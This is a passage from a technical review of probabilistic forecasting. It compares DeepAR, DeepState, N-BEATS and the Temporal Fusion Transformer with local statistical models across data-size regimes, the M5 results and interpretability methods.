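Counting windows overstates the amount of information, because each car parts window spans 16 months and the same month appears in many windows. The 35,000 windows come from only 43,932 monthly values, not many more than the network's 33,280 weights. Having so few observations per weight did not ruin DeepAR's forecasts. Its average loss on car parts, relative to the strongest earlier method, was 0.94, compared with 1.23 for exponential smoothing fitted to each part separately.

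For the full Amazon dataset, the global network has fewer parameters than a set of separate local-level models, one per product. Its three layers of 120 cells have about 300,000 weights, while the local-level models would need more than a million variances in total.

Salinas and colleagues conclude that DeepAR works on medium-sized data sets with "only a few hundred time series". Their evidence is the electricity data, where 370 customers each have about 5,800 hours of training data, or more than two million values in total. They did not test a few hundred short series, such as 300 products with three years of monthly sales, or measure how accuracy changes as series are removed. Neupane's later test used only 38 homes, and DeepAR's intervals were somewhat too narrow.

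AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm*, the documentation for Amazon's commercial version, requires at least 300 observations across all training series to run the software. Eight car parts with 42 months of data each would meet that minimum, but meeting it does not mean the forecasts will be good. According to the same page, ARIMA or exponential smoothing might be more accurate for a single series, and DeepAR starts to outperform them with "hundreds of related time series". AWS's *Algorithms support for time-series forecasting* also recommends hundreds of series for Amazon's convolutional quantile network. The DeepAR page gives no test results for its threshold of hundreds of series, but that threshold fits the published experiments better than the 300-observation minimum does.

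### Do the series have to be alike?

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020) prove in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* that pooling does not require the series to behave alike, at least in terms of the forecasts a global model can express. One shared equation can express suitable forecasts both for a product that sells steadily and for one that follows the seasons.

When a forecaster fits a separate model to every series, each forecast depends only on that series' history. A single global function can therefore match all the local forecasts by mapping each history to the forecast its local model gives. Two series with identical histories cause no conflict, because a local method would give them identical forecasts too. Such a function exists for any set of local models, however different the series are.

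The proof does not hold if the global model uses only recent values. Two products may have sold the same amounts over the past four weeks but have very different histories before that. A global model with a four-week memory would give both the same forecast, even though separate local models could forecast them differently. Montero-Manso and Hyndman therefore recommend longer memories for global models than for local ones.

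The proof also leaves open whether training will find the right function. For that, Montero-Manso and Hyndman compare how far the error on new data can exceed the error on the training data. With K independent series, N independent observations in each and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the excess is, with probability at least 1 − δ, less than

√[(log C + log(2/δ)) / (2NK)],

where C is the number of functions from which the method can choose. If a local method chooses one of three functions for each series, it has 3ᴷ possible combinations. Log C then grows in proportion to K and cancels the benefit of having more series. For a global method, C stays fixed.

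For example, with 1,000 series of 40 observations each and δ = 0.05, the local method with three choices per series has a limit of 0.117, while a global method that chooses among a million functions has a limit of 0.015. With enough series, a global model can be far more complex than any of the local models and still be less likely to overfit.

The formula is too loose to show how much data a real network needs. If each weight is a 64-bit number, the limit is about 4.1 for the car parts network and about 1.03 for 1,046 local-level models. Both are useless because no error can exceed 1. Montero-Manso and Hyndman use the limits only to compare methods, and acknowledge that a better limit does not guarantee a smaller error. Even for comparing methods, the formula would favour the local-level models until there were 16,640 car parts, yet DeepAR did well with 1,046.

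Their experiments are more persuasive. On 617 monthly series from many different fields, a single linear equation with 25 coefficients had lower errors than the standard local methods, including ARIMA, which needed about 1,600 parameters for the same series. Across several collections, the local methods fitted the training data better but lost more accuracy on new data. Even a global deep network had a smaller gap between training error and test error than the local methods.

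Montero-Manso and Hyndman also divided a large set of monthly series into ten groups at random and fitted a global linear model to each group. This improved the forecasts, although the series within a group were no more alike than those in the full set. A single linear model had been too simple for the whole set, and using ten added flexibility.

Dissimilar series can still make a global model less accurate in practice. When the researchers mixed 100,000 yearly, monthly, daily and other series and gave the global models only the last 12 values, the local methods were more accurate. Grouping the series by frequency helped a lot, and the deep network then beat two of the three local methods. These tests measured only point errors. A shared model's intervals might match the average error across all series but be too wide for steady products and too narrow for volatile ones.

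### What won at Walmart

The M5 competition of 2020 tested these ideas on more than five years of daily sales data for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. Teams forecast the next 28 days of sales for individual products in each store and for totals at higher levels, 42,840 series in all. One track scored point forecasts, and the other scored forecasts of nine quantiles from 0.005 to 0.995. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021) describes the second track.

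In *The M5 Accuracy competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report that the winner of the first track averaged forecasts from LightGBM, the decision-tree method, and had an error 22.4 per cent lower than that of exponential smoothing. An average of 43 LSTM networks based on DeepAR came third, with an error 20.2 per cent lower. Among the top 50 teams, these networks had the lowest errors for product sales in each state and across all stores.

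According to Makridakis and colleagues, essentially all the top 50 methods learned across series, although the organisers had descriptions of only 17. Even with plentiful data, only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5 per cent, beat exponential smoothing. The top teams' gains were mostly in the totals, where their errors were up to 40 per cent lower on average, compared with about 3 per cent for individual products. Sales of one product in one store are so irregular that most of the noise remains even with tens of millions of observations from other products.

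Decision trees also won the uncertainty track. The best result for individual products in each store came from a much simpler model, by de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*. It came sixth of 909 overall. The model is a state space form of exponential smoothing in which three numbers are fitted to each series: the current level z, a smoothing factor α and a number θ that controls the spread. Sales on day t have a negative binomial distribution with mean λ = z × l and variance λ(1 + θ), where l is a multiplier for the season and the calendar. After each day, the level becomes

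new z = α × (sales / l) + (1 − α) × z.

Suppose the level is 2 and Saturday's multiplier is 1.5. The forecast mean is 3, and with θ = 1 the variance is 6. If the store sells 6 units, the adjusted sales are 6 / 1.5 = 4, and with α = 0.1 the level rises to 2.2.

A single slow-selling product has too few sales to show a clear weekly or yearly pattern, so De Rezende and colleagues calculated the multipliers from the total sales of each department in each store and applied them to every product there. They also entered the days of the month on which food benefits raise grocery sales in each state, a pattern that a network would have to learn from the data. The model shares the seasonal pattern between products, as a global model does, but fits the level separately for each product.

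Networks were close behind the track's winner on the same product-level data. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared the winner with DeepAR and the convolutional quantile network of Wen and colleagues. The table shows quantile losses at three levels and the average over all nine.

| Model | 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.995 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the uncertainty track | 0.698 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |
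| DeepAR, negative binomial output | 0.705 | 0.202 | 0.074 | 0.347 |
| Convolutional quantile network | 0.712 | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.351 |
| DeepAR, default Student-t output | 0.766 | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.440 |

DeepAR with a negative binomial output was only 1 per cent worse than the winner at the median but 35 per cent worse at the 0.995 quantile, so an evaluation of point forecasts would have missed most of the difference. The default output did far worse with the same data, so assuming a suitable distribution helped more here than any plausible increase in the number of products would have. Januschowski and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, attribute the success of trees largely to mature software that needs little adjustment, and do not argue that networks lacked data.

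### When there is little to learn

Noise also raises the amount of data a model needs. Suppose 25 past values together explain 1 per cent of the variance of tomorrow's share return. Estimating a regression's 25 coefficients from n observations adds about 25/n of the noise variance to its squared error, so the regression needs about 2,500 observations, or ten years of trading days, just to match a forecast that ignores the past. If the past values explained half the variance, a few dozen observations would be enough.

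The US Office of Financial Research's *Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026) shows how much this matters in finance. It summarises a benchmark of twelve methods on 25 data sets. The table gives R², the share of the historical average's squared error that a method removes. A negative value means the method did worse than the historical average. Basis spreads are price gaps between nearly equivalent financial positions and tend to widen when funding is scarce.

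| Methods | Basis spreads, median | Basis spreads, mean | Returns, median | Returns, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical statistical | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Hybrid | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.03 | −0.35 |
| Deep learning | 0.62 | 0.54 | −0.03 | −0.26 |

Basis spreads have recurring patterns, such as funding pressure at the end of each quarter, and the flexible methods made better use of them. In the Office of Financial Research's figures, the median R² rose from 0.57 to 0.62, and the deep networks' median scaled error was 29 per cent lower than the classical methods'. Both gains are smaller than the doubling of predictive accuracy that the Office describes.

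No family of methods in the benchmark beat the historical average on R² for returns on shares, bonds and currencies. The typical deep network was about as good as the typical classical method, but the means show that some of the flexible methods did much worse. The benchmark did not vary the amount of training data, so we can't tell whether the methods had too little data or there was nothing to learn. It also doesn't report interval coverage.

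### Few series

A single long series, such as the hourly load of one power grid, may contain tens of thousands of observations, but a network trained on it alone can still overfit. The history is long enough to hold back several months and use the forecast errors from that period to set the width of the prediction intervals. This can correct the intervals' average coverage, but it does not make the forecasts more accurate.

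Held-out data help much less with extreme quantiles. Petneházi's single-stock networks trained on about 1,760 trading days, and fewer than two of those days should fall beyond the 0.1 per cent quantile. Pooling 100 stocks raises the expected number to about 176, but these cases are not independent, because a market crash affects many stocks on the same day.

### Short series

A new product has little or no history, but its retailer may have launched thousands of others. AWS's *Build a cold start forecasting model by using DeepAR* recommends a global model here because ARIMA and exponential smoothing rely on each product's own past.

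Learning from earlier launches also helps the network set the spread of its forecasts. Suppose new products' average weekly sales have variance 9, and each product's weekly sales vary around its own average with variance 4. A forecast for a product with no history should have variance 9 + 4 = 13. After four weeks of sales, the remaining uncertainty about the product's average has variance 0.9, so the forecast variance should fall to 4.9.

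A global network can learn both figures without a prior or any explicit estimate of uncertainty. DeepAR's training windows include earlier launches, and one of its inputs is the product's age. If sales of new products vary widely around the forecasts, maximizing the likelihood trains the network to predict a large standard deviation at low ages. The observation noise it learns from many products therefore includes the uncertainty about a new product's average.

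This works only if the training data contain enough launches. The standard error of an estimate of the variance between products is about 47 per cent with ten launches and about 4 per cent with 1,000. Salinas and colleagues show example forecasts for new products but do not report accuracy or coverage separately for them. DeepTCN's forecasts for warehouses with short histories did well on squared error but less well on percentage error.

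If there are only a few series and all of them are short, the data alone don't provide enough information. A hierarchical prior like Chapados's can supply the rest, as can a latent-state model inside the network, which Rangapuram and colleagues tested with two to four weeks of data. Another option is a pretrained forecaster, which has already learned from other series.

### Rare events

Thousands of long series can still contain few examples of an important event. Five years of Walmart data contain five Christmases, however many products the stores sell. A network trained on data with only one shopping festival can learn precisely how each type of product sold that year, but not how festivals differ from year to year.

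Suppose a retailer has 10,000 products that each sell 10 units on a normal day. A festival multiplies sales by 3 on average, but the multiplier varies between years with a standard deviation of 0.5 and is the same for all products. A network trained on data from one festival forecasts the same multiplier for the next. Its error is the difference between the two years' multipliers, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. That is about 7 units a day for one product and 71,000 units a day for the whole retailer.

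Suppose also that each product's festival sales vary independently with a standard deviation of 20 units, which the network can estimate from the differences between products. For a single product, the correct standard deviation is √(20² + 7.1²), or about 21, so an interval based on 20 is almost right. For the total, the independent variation mostly cancels out and has a standard deviation of only 2,000 units. A network that treats the products as independent would therefore understate the spread of the total by a factor of about 35, even though its intervals for single products look well calibrated.

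Adding more products would not help, because they would all share the same festival. With data from five festivals, the standard deviation of the error in the multiplier would fall from 0.71 to 0.55, and the forecaster could estimate the variation between years from five examples. A Bayesian modeller with one festival can put a prior on that variation and get a wider interval, but the interval's width would depend almost entirely on the prior.

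## What can be read from the inside of each kind of model?

Suppose a shop sold about 100 units this week and its model forecasts 130 for next week. Before ordering more stock, the manager may want to know why the forecast rises. An interpretable model would help with three tasks:

1. split the forecast into named parts, such as trend and promotion, that add up to it;
2. trace the forecast to its inputs, such as last week's sales or the price;
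3. change an assumption, such as that growth will continue, and see what happens to the forecast.

A model can do one of these well and another badly.

### The rise in a latent-state model

A latent-state model does the first task as part of making the forecast. Suppose there is no promotion or seasonal effect this week, so the level alone accounts for the 100 units. The model gives the following estimates for next week.

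| Part | Estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 95 to 105 |
| Trend | +2 | 1 to 3 |
| Season | +8 | 4 to 12 |
| Promotion | +20 | 14 to 26 |
| Expected sales | 130 | 121 to 139 |
| Actual sales, with observation noise | 130 | 117 to 143 |

Two-thirds of the rise comes from the promotion, and its interval shows how uncertain that figure is. (The intervals for the last two rows assume that the errors in the four parts are independent.)

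In the linear Gaussian version, tracing the forecast to past sales is also exact, because the Kalman filter's forecast is a weighted sum of those sales. In the local-level example with variances 1 and 4, the weights settle at 0.39 for the latest day, 0.24 for the day before and 0.15 for the day before that.

For the third task, the manager can cancel the promotion, which lowers the forecast to 110. Or the manager can assume growth stops now, which lowers next week's forecast by 2 units and the forecast for ten weeks ahead by 20.

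### The same rise in a network

An LSTM might also forecast 130. If its last layer has 40 cells, the forecast is exactly the sum of a constant and 40 products, each one cell's output times a weight. But knowing that the seventeenth product is 6.2 doesn't help a manager.

The hidden numbers have no fixed meaning because many sets of weights give identical forecasts. Swapping two cells along with all their connections leaves the forecasts unchanged, as does reversing the sign of a cell's stored value and of every weight applied to its output. A number that rises with demand after one training run may therefore fall with demand after another. Benidis and colleagues describe the output of the last hidden layer as a learned "nonlinear feature representation" of the inputs. Training favors features that help the forecast, whether or not they correspond to a trend or a season.

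The manager can still switch off the promotion input and run the network again. But no single number in the network represents growth, so the manager can't switch growth off directly. Most methods for explaining networks therefore work on the second task.

### Gradients and perturbations

The gradient measures how much the forecast changes when an input changes slightly. Suppose the network has learned that each percentage point of discount adds 2 units of sales up to 10 per cent, and nothing beyond that. At a 15 per cent discount the gradient is zero, although the discount adds 20 units to the forecast.

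Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over the path from a baseline to the actual input. From a baseline of no discount, the average gradient is 2 × 10/15 = 1.33, and multiplying by 15 gives the correct 20. Perturbation methods, which replace an input with a baseline value and rerun the network, also give 20 here.

When inputs interact, there may be no single correct way to divide a forecast among them. Suppose the network multiplies an estimate from past sales by a promotion factor. With baseline inputs the estimate is 80 and the factor is 1, and with the actual inputs they are 100 and 1.3. If the analyst replaces the baseline sales history with the actual one first, the forecast goes from 80 to 100 to 130, so the history contributes 20 units and the promotion 30. In the opposite order it goes from 80 to 104 to 130, so the history contributes 26 and the promotion 24. Shapley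 values average over all orders, which gives 23 for the history and 27 for the promotion. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, approximates them.

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, applied the fixed-order version to a network of dilated convolutions trained on 174,685 grocery series from Ecuador's Corporación Favorita. The contributions add up exactly to each forecast. Kechyn chose this method partly because SHAP could give promotions almost no credit for an item that was nearly always on promotion.

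An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the network actually computes. To check this, Kechyn ranked the inputs of 30 randomly chosen series by importance and masked them in that order. The forecasts changed significantly faster than with random masking. Revealing the important inputs first also restored the original forecast faster. But random order is an easy baseline to beat, and the results varied greatly between series. Kechyn also seems to have ranked single inputs by their SHAP scores, in which case the test doesn't directly check the grouped contributions that add up to the forecast.

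Kechyn then compared the importance of promotion days with that of other days in 40 series that had a fair number of both. The median ratio was 1.02, and only about a fifth of the series had a ratio above 2. The network received only past promotions, not those planned for the forecast days, so this result doesn't show that promotions have little effect on grocery sales.

### Tests with known answers

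On real data, nobody knows which inputs a network should have used. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) therefore built 70 artificial data sets in which the relevant inputs were known. Each example had 50 variables over 50 time steps, mostly random. In most of the data sets, the researchers raised the values in a small block of variables and times for one class of examples and lowered them for the other. They trained LSTMs, TCNs and Transformers to tell the classes apart and kept only the networks with an accuracy above 95 per cent. They then applied ten saliency methods, which score every variable at every time step, to these networks.

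Methods that score inputs by importance usually found the important time steps but not the important variables. When a time step mattered, they gave high scores to almost all the variables at that step. No method was clearly better than the others, and many results were close to random. The type of network affected the results more than the choice of method. For LSTMs, masking the inputs with the highest scores reduced accuracy about as much as masking inputs at random.

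For the shop, a saliency map might correctly identify the week of the last promotion but not show whether that week's price, promotion or sales mattered. Maps for a TCN were accurate when the researchers rearranged the data into a single variable, so this problem is less worrying for a network that sees only past sales.

Ismail and colleagues also proposed a partial remedy, which scores each time step by masking all its variables, then scores each variable by masking it alone, and multiplies the two scores. On one data set, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall for a TCN from 0.33 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect.

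The task was classification, and forecasting could be easier or harder to explain. Recent work on forecasting is somewhat more encouraging. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) reports that its measures consistently found the expected past values in several kinds of network forecasting one step ahead, but that they can mislead if the network forecasts poorly. *NVExplain* (2026) compares several methods on real data. Integrated gradients scored highest for faithfulness on influenza data, at 76 per cent, compared with 67 for one version of the paper's own method. The fuller version of that method did well on one data set and worse on three others. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) builds a forecasting benchmark with planted causes, because the results of tests that mask real inputs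 depend on how the researcher masks them.

Some researchers object to the form of these explanations. *PAX-TS* (2025) argues that one importance score for a whole forecast is not enough. A score for average accuracy over the next three months is little help to a manager who asks about next week's rise. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores cannot faithfully explain a time series model's overall behaviour, even if each score is computed correctly.

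### Weights built into the Temporal Fusion Transformer

Another approach is to build the explanation into the network. In *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) designed a direct quantile forecaster with two sets of weights for users to inspect.

The first set of weights applies to the variables. At each time step, the network turns every variable into a vector, gives each variable a positive weight so that the weights add up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum. The second set applies to the time steps, in an attention layer that combines information from different times, again with positive weights that add up to 1. Standard attention runs several such layers, called heads, side by side. Each head transforms the information differently, so their weights aren't comparable. Lim and colleagues made all heads share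 one transformation, which lets users average the weights into a single pattern.

The network's losses were on average 7 per cent lower than the next best model's at the median and 9 per cent lower at the 0.9 quantile, so having readable weights did not make it less accurate. The table shows some of the median variable weights for grocery sales, from the same Favorita data that Kechyn used.

| Variable | Weight among past inputs | Weight among known future inputs |
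|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.324 | – |
| National holidays | 0.138 | 0.220 |
| Month | 0.122 | 0.155 |
| Promotion | 0.075 | 0.170 |
| Local holidays | 0.068 | 0.151 |
| Day of the week | 0.007 | 0.065 |

These weights are plausible, but they do not explain the rise from 100 to 130. The 0.170 for promotions has no sign or unit, so the manager can't tell from it whether the promotion adds 20 units or removes 5. A factor with a low weight may still be important. The day of the week has almost no weight among the past inputs, yet the attention weights show a weekly pattern, because the network can learn the weekly cycle from sales seven days earlier without using the day-of-week input.

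The two sets of weights also don't separate the inputs cleanly. The network computes each variable's weight from all the variables together, so the price can affect the forecast by changing the weight on promotions. And an LSTM processes the series before the attention layer, so high attention to last Monday may reflect information from the days before it.

Lim and colleagues showed that the mechanisms matter for accuracy. Replacing the changing variable weights with fixed ones raised the loss at the 0.9 quantile by about 4 per cent on average. They checked whether the weights made sense, but not whether the variables with the highest weights had the most effect on the forecasts.

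Other researchers have since tested attention weights in other forecasting networks, with mixed results. Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, studied forecasts of Panama's hourly electricity load. Their network gives an attention weight to the weather and calendar data for each of the next 24 hours. Over 31 days, the hour with the highest weight was never the peak hour and missed it by a median of five hours. The forecast itself put the peak at the right hour on 52 per cent of days, with a median error of zero, so the highest weight was not a reliable guide to the forecast peak.

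The attention was not random, since its pattern was similar from day to day and became almost flat when the researchers replaced the recorded weather for those 24 hours with average values. When they trained the network three times from different starting weights, the median error of the attention peak was 4.5, 6 and 1 hours, so the explanation depended on the training run although the forecasts were about equally good. This is a narrow test, because the weather at noon could well help to forecast an evening peak. But it shows that an attention pattern can be similar from day to day and respond to the inputs, and still be the wrong answer to a particular question.

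*CVTA* (2026) reports the opposite for a model of irregularly timed measurements, concluding that the model's attention weights are faithful. The test compares how much the errors grow after removing the three variables with the most attention and after removing the three with the least. Users therefore have to test each network's weights for the question they want to answer.

### Trend and season inside N-BEATS

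*N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) presents a network that splits a forecast into parts, using blocks of ordinary layers. Each block outputs a partial forecast and a reconstruction of the part of the history it can explain. The network subtracts that reconstruction from the history and passes the remainder to the next block. The final forecast is the sum of the partial forecasts.

In the interpretable version, the first blocks can output only a smooth curve and the later ones only waves:

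trend(t) = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² + …

season(t) = sum over i of [aᵢ cos(2πit) + bᵢ sin(2πit)],

where t runs from 0 at the first future step to almost 1 at the last. The layers compute the coefficients θ, a and b from the history. With a six-week horizon, θ₀ = 102 and θ₁ = 12 give a trend of 102 next week that rises by 2 units a week.

The restriction barely affected accuracy. On the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, the interpretable version scored 0.798 and the unrestricted version 0.797, where lower is better and a simple seasonally adjusted forecast scores 1. The interpretable version was slightly better on the earlier M3 data and slightly worse on tourism data. In the unrestricted version, the partial forecasts had no recognisable meaning.

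The shop can learn less from the parts of an N-BEATS forecast than from those of the latent-state model. N-BEATS uses only past sales, so it has no promotion part. If it forecasts the extra 20 units, they must appear as trend or season. It gives point forecasts, so its parts have no intervals. The published scores also come from the median forecast of 180 networks, which usually doesn't equal the median trend plus the median season.

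The split between trend and seasonality isn't unique either. The first wave, with i = 0, is a flat line, and so is the trend's θ₀ term, so the network can move any amount from one to the other without changing the forecast. For an 18-month forecast, the seasonal blocks can combine 17 independent shapes to fit 18 values, which is enough to approximate most trends. The clean curves in the paper's six example plots therefore partly result from the order of the blocks and from how training happened to divide the forecast between them.

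### Named components can mislead too

Latent-state models can also produce the same forecasts from different internal values. In a model with a level and a separate number for each day of the week, adding 5 to all seven daily numbers and subtracting 5 from the level leaves every forecast unchanged. Modellers usually prevent this by making the daily numbers add up to zero. Statisticians call a component identifiable if enough data would determine its value.

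No such rule helps when two causes always occur together. Suppose the shop has run its promotion only in festival weeks, and sales in those weeks averaged 28 units above a level of 100, with an error variance of 4. The data determine the sum of the two effects but not how it is split between them, so the split depends on the prior. The table compares two priors, both centred on zero.

| Prior standard deviation | Season | Promotion | Festival week with promotion | Festival week without |
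|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season 10, promotion 10 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 127.5 | 113.7 |
| Season 5, promotion 15 | 2.8 | 24.8 | 127.6 | 102.8 |

Both versions give almost the same forecast for the usual festival week, so past accuracy cannot show which is right. But their forecasts differ by 11 units if the manager cancels the promotion. With the first prior, the Bayesian model gives some warning, because the standard deviation is about 7 for each effect but only 2 for their sum. The second prior, however, gives narrower intervals for the separate effects without any more data. The modeller can discover the problem by refitting the model with a different prior.

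The split between components is especially likely to fail when they can explain the same pattern. *Local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing models* describes a family with both a global and a local trend, which can partly account for the same growth. The split between level and noise can also fail. In simulations by Auger-Méthé and colleagues, fitted models often attributed all the variation to the state. In a demand forecast, a chart of the level would then show random noise as real changes in demand.

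Even a well-identified component may not be a cause. Suppose the shop runs promotions in weeks when it would sell 12 more units than usual anyway, and the promotion itself adds 8. If no other component accounts for the busy weeks, the model will estimate a promotion effect of 20 units with a narrow interval. Its forecasts will be right as long as the shop keeps running promotions in busy weeks, but a promotion in a quiet week will add only 8 units. Kechyn gives the same warning for networks, where a large attribution shows that the model relies on promotions but doesn't show that promotions cause sales. Running promotions in randomly chosen weeks would separate the two effects for either kind of model.

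### How often is an opaque model needed?

If a simple model forecasts as well as a network in most situations, the forecaster could use the network only when the simple model does worse. In *AALF* ("almost always linear forecasting"), Jakobs and Liebig (2026) tested this on more than 3,500 series and concluded that choosing a simple autoregressive or exponential smoothing model almost every time gives competitive forecasts.

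An earlier version of the study, from 2024, has detailed results for autoregression. Jakobs and Liebig fitted a separate autoregression to each series and trained three global networks, including DeepAR, on each data set. All forecasts were one step ahead. The table gives the root mean squared error of the autoregression and the best network.

| Data | Series | Autoregression | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
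| Weather, daily | 2,997 | 0.673 | 0.665 |
| KDD Cup, hourly | 255 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Solar power, hourly | 137 | 0.220 | 0.193 |
| NN5 banking data, daily | 111 | 0.735 | 0.685 |
| Pedestrian counts, hourly | 66 | 0.287 | 0.232 |
| Australian electricity, half-hourly | 5 | 0.086 | 0.063 |

The network hardly helped on the weather data, which make up 84 per cent of the series, but it reduced the error by 19 per cent on the pedestrian data and 27 per cent on the electricity data.

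Jakobs and Liebig then calculated how well a selector would do if it could see both models' errors before choosing between them. On most of the data sets, it needed the network for only 10 to 15 per cent of forecasts to match the network's accuracy. But choosing in hindsight reduces error even when neither model is better. If two models have independent normal errors with mean zero and the same variance, picking the smaller error each time cuts the mean squared error by 64 per cent. No real forecaster can reach the 10 to 15 per cent figure, because it has to choose before the errors are known.

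In practice, a selector has to choose a model before the outcome is known. The researchers trained one on held-back data and could set how often it should prefer the linear model. It did better than two established selection methods with a target of 50 per cent, about as well with 60 or 70 per cent, and worse than both with targets above 80 per cent. The evidence from this version is therefore stronger for preferring the linear model more than half the time than for preferring it almost always.

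The selector also makes the process less transparent than that share suggests. It is an ensemble of random forests, which are hard to interpret, and one of its inputs is the difference between the two forecasts, so the network has to run every time. The study measured only point errors, so it doesn't show how often a linear model's intervals would be good enough.

Other recent work finds simple models hard to beat. *LGB+* (2026) describes how an autoregression with four past values often outperforms a random forest in macroeconomic forecasting, where samples are small. Its model sums a linear part and a decision-tree part, so each forecast splits into those two contributions. *Super-Linear* (Nochumsohn, 2026) replaces a deep pretrained network with a set of linear models for different frequencies and reports strong results across benchmarks.

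But a linear model doesn't automatically do all three tasks. An autoregression on the last 48 half-hours of electricity load traces each forecast exactly to those 48 values, but it has no separate level, trend or season. Neighbouring half-hours are also so similar that shifting weight from one to the next barely changes the forecast, so the individual weights may mean as little as the split between season and promotion in the festival week.

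## Does putting a latent state inside the network help?

A network trained on thousands of series can learn how holidays and prices affect sales, but its hidden values have no fixed meaning. A latent-state model has a level and seasonal pattern that people can interpret, but someone has to set it up for each series. Several research groups have tried to combine the two. In DeepState, the best-known attempt, Rangapuram and colleagues use a network to set the parameters of a latent-state model, which then makes the forecast.

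### How DeepState works

Each series has its own linear Gaussian latent-state model:

lₜ = Fₜlₜ₋₁ + gₜηₜ

yₜ = aₜ′lₜ₋₁ + bₜ + σₜεₜ

Here l is the state, y is the observation, and η and ε are standard normal draws. F carries the state forward, and a picks out the parts that enter the observation. g sets the size of the random changes in the state, σ sets the size of the observation noise, and b is added directly to the forecast, for example for a promotion. A classical forecaster usually keeps these parameters constant and estimates them separately for each series. In DeepState, they can change at every step, and one LSTM computes them for all the series.

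1. The modeller chooses the components. For hourly data, Rangapuram and colleagues used 24 latent numbers for the hour of the day and seven for the day of the week.
2. The LSTM reads the covariates, which include an identifier for the series, and outputs the parameters for every past and future hour.
3. A Kalman filter with these parameters runs through the recorded values and computes their likelihood.
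4. Training adjusts the LSTM's weights to raise the total log-likelihood over all the series.
5. To make a forecast, the program draws a state from the filter's distribution for the last recorded hour and simulates the two equations forward. Repeating this gives a set of sample paths.

In the earlier shop example, the level was 10, its variance before the next sale was 5, and the noise variance was 4. Suppose the LSTM has learned that festival days add 20 units and raise the noise variance to 36. The forecast for such a day has mean 30 and variance 41. If the shop sells 36 units, that is 6 more than the forecast, as before. But the gain is now 5/41 instead of 5/9, so the level rises to 10.7 instead of 13.3.

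The model uses the recorded values only in the likelihood in step 3, never as inputs to the network, so the filter can skip a missing value and gives a noisy one less weight. The LSTM also needs to run only once for all the paths, so a 24-hour forecast takes 24 network steps, compared with 4,800 for DeepAR with 200 paths. Because the state carries over from hour to hour, the paths also give a distribution for totals.

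The same design also makes DeepState's variances depend only on the covariates, so it can't learn to widen the next interval after highly unusual sales, as DeepAR can. It also treats the trained weights as certain, and its normal distribution allows negative sales.

### Two, three and four weeks of data

If the assumed structure replaces some of the data, DeepState should do best when histories are short. Rangapuram and colleagues trained four methods on two, three and four weeks of hourly electricity and road traffic data and forecast the following seven days. The DeepTCN comparison used the same datasets. Each cell gives the quantile loss at the 0.5 and 0.9 levels, including a factor of two that Chen and colleagues left out.

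| Data and method | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: ARIMA | 0.283 / 0.109 | 0.291 / 0.112 | 0.30 / 0.11 |
| Electricity: exponential smoothing | 0.121 / 0.101 | 0.130 / 0.110 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Electricity: DeepAR | 0.153 / 0.147 | 0.147 / 0.132 | 0.125 / 0.080 |
| Electricity: DeepState | 0.087 / 0.050 | 0.085 / 0.052 | 0.085 / 0.057 |
| Traffic: ARIMA | 0.492 / 0.280 | 0.492 / 0.289 | 0.501 / 0.298 |
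| Traffic: exponential smoothing | 0.621 / 0.650 | 0.509 / 0.529 | 0.532 / 0.60 |
| Traffic: DeepAR | 0.177 / 0.153 | 0.126 / 0.096 | 0.219 / 0.138 |
| Traffic: DeepState | 0.168 / 0.117 | 0.170 / 0.113 | 0.168 / 0.114 |

The electricity results fit the expectation. With two weeks of data, DeepState's median loss was 43 per cent lower than DeepAR's, and even exponential smoothing beat DeepAR. With four weeks, DeepAR beat exponential smoothing, and DeepState's loss was 32 per cent lower than DeepAR's. DeepState's loss hardly changed between the two, so two weeks of data seem to have been enough for it.

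The traffic results are harder to interpret because DeepAR was clearly ahead with three weeks of data, then did much worse with four. Random variation between training runs may explain part of this. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepAR ten times on one week of the same kinds of data, its median loss for a 72-hour electricity forecast was 0.216, with a spread of 0.054 between runs. DeepState's lead over DeepAR at two weeks, 0.066, is not much larger than that spread, and Rangapuram and colleagues report no repeated runs.

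Each series in this experiment is short, but two weeks of hourly records from 370 customers still give more than 124,000 values. Many short series with strong daily cycles are also the kind of data that best suits a shared network with built-in seasons.

### Where the advantage disappears

Rangapuram and colleagues also forecast one day ahead, starting a new forecast each day for a week. DeepAR's median loss was slightly lower than their model's, at 0.075 against 0.083 on electricity and 0.161 against 0.167 on traffic. They call the results comparable, which is fair for the median, but at the 0.9 quantile DeepAR's loss on electricity was 29 per cent lower, at 0.040 against 0.056.

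Four more data sets gave mixed results.

| Data | Series | Exponential smoothing | DeepAR | DeepState |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 competition, hourly | 414 | 0.054 / 0.027 | 0.090 / 0.030 | 0.044 / 0.027 |
| Car parts, monthly | 1,046 | 1.639 / 1.009 | 1.273 / 1.086 | 1.470 / 0.935 |
| Tourism, monthly | 366 | 0.093 / 0.054 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.138 / 0.067 |
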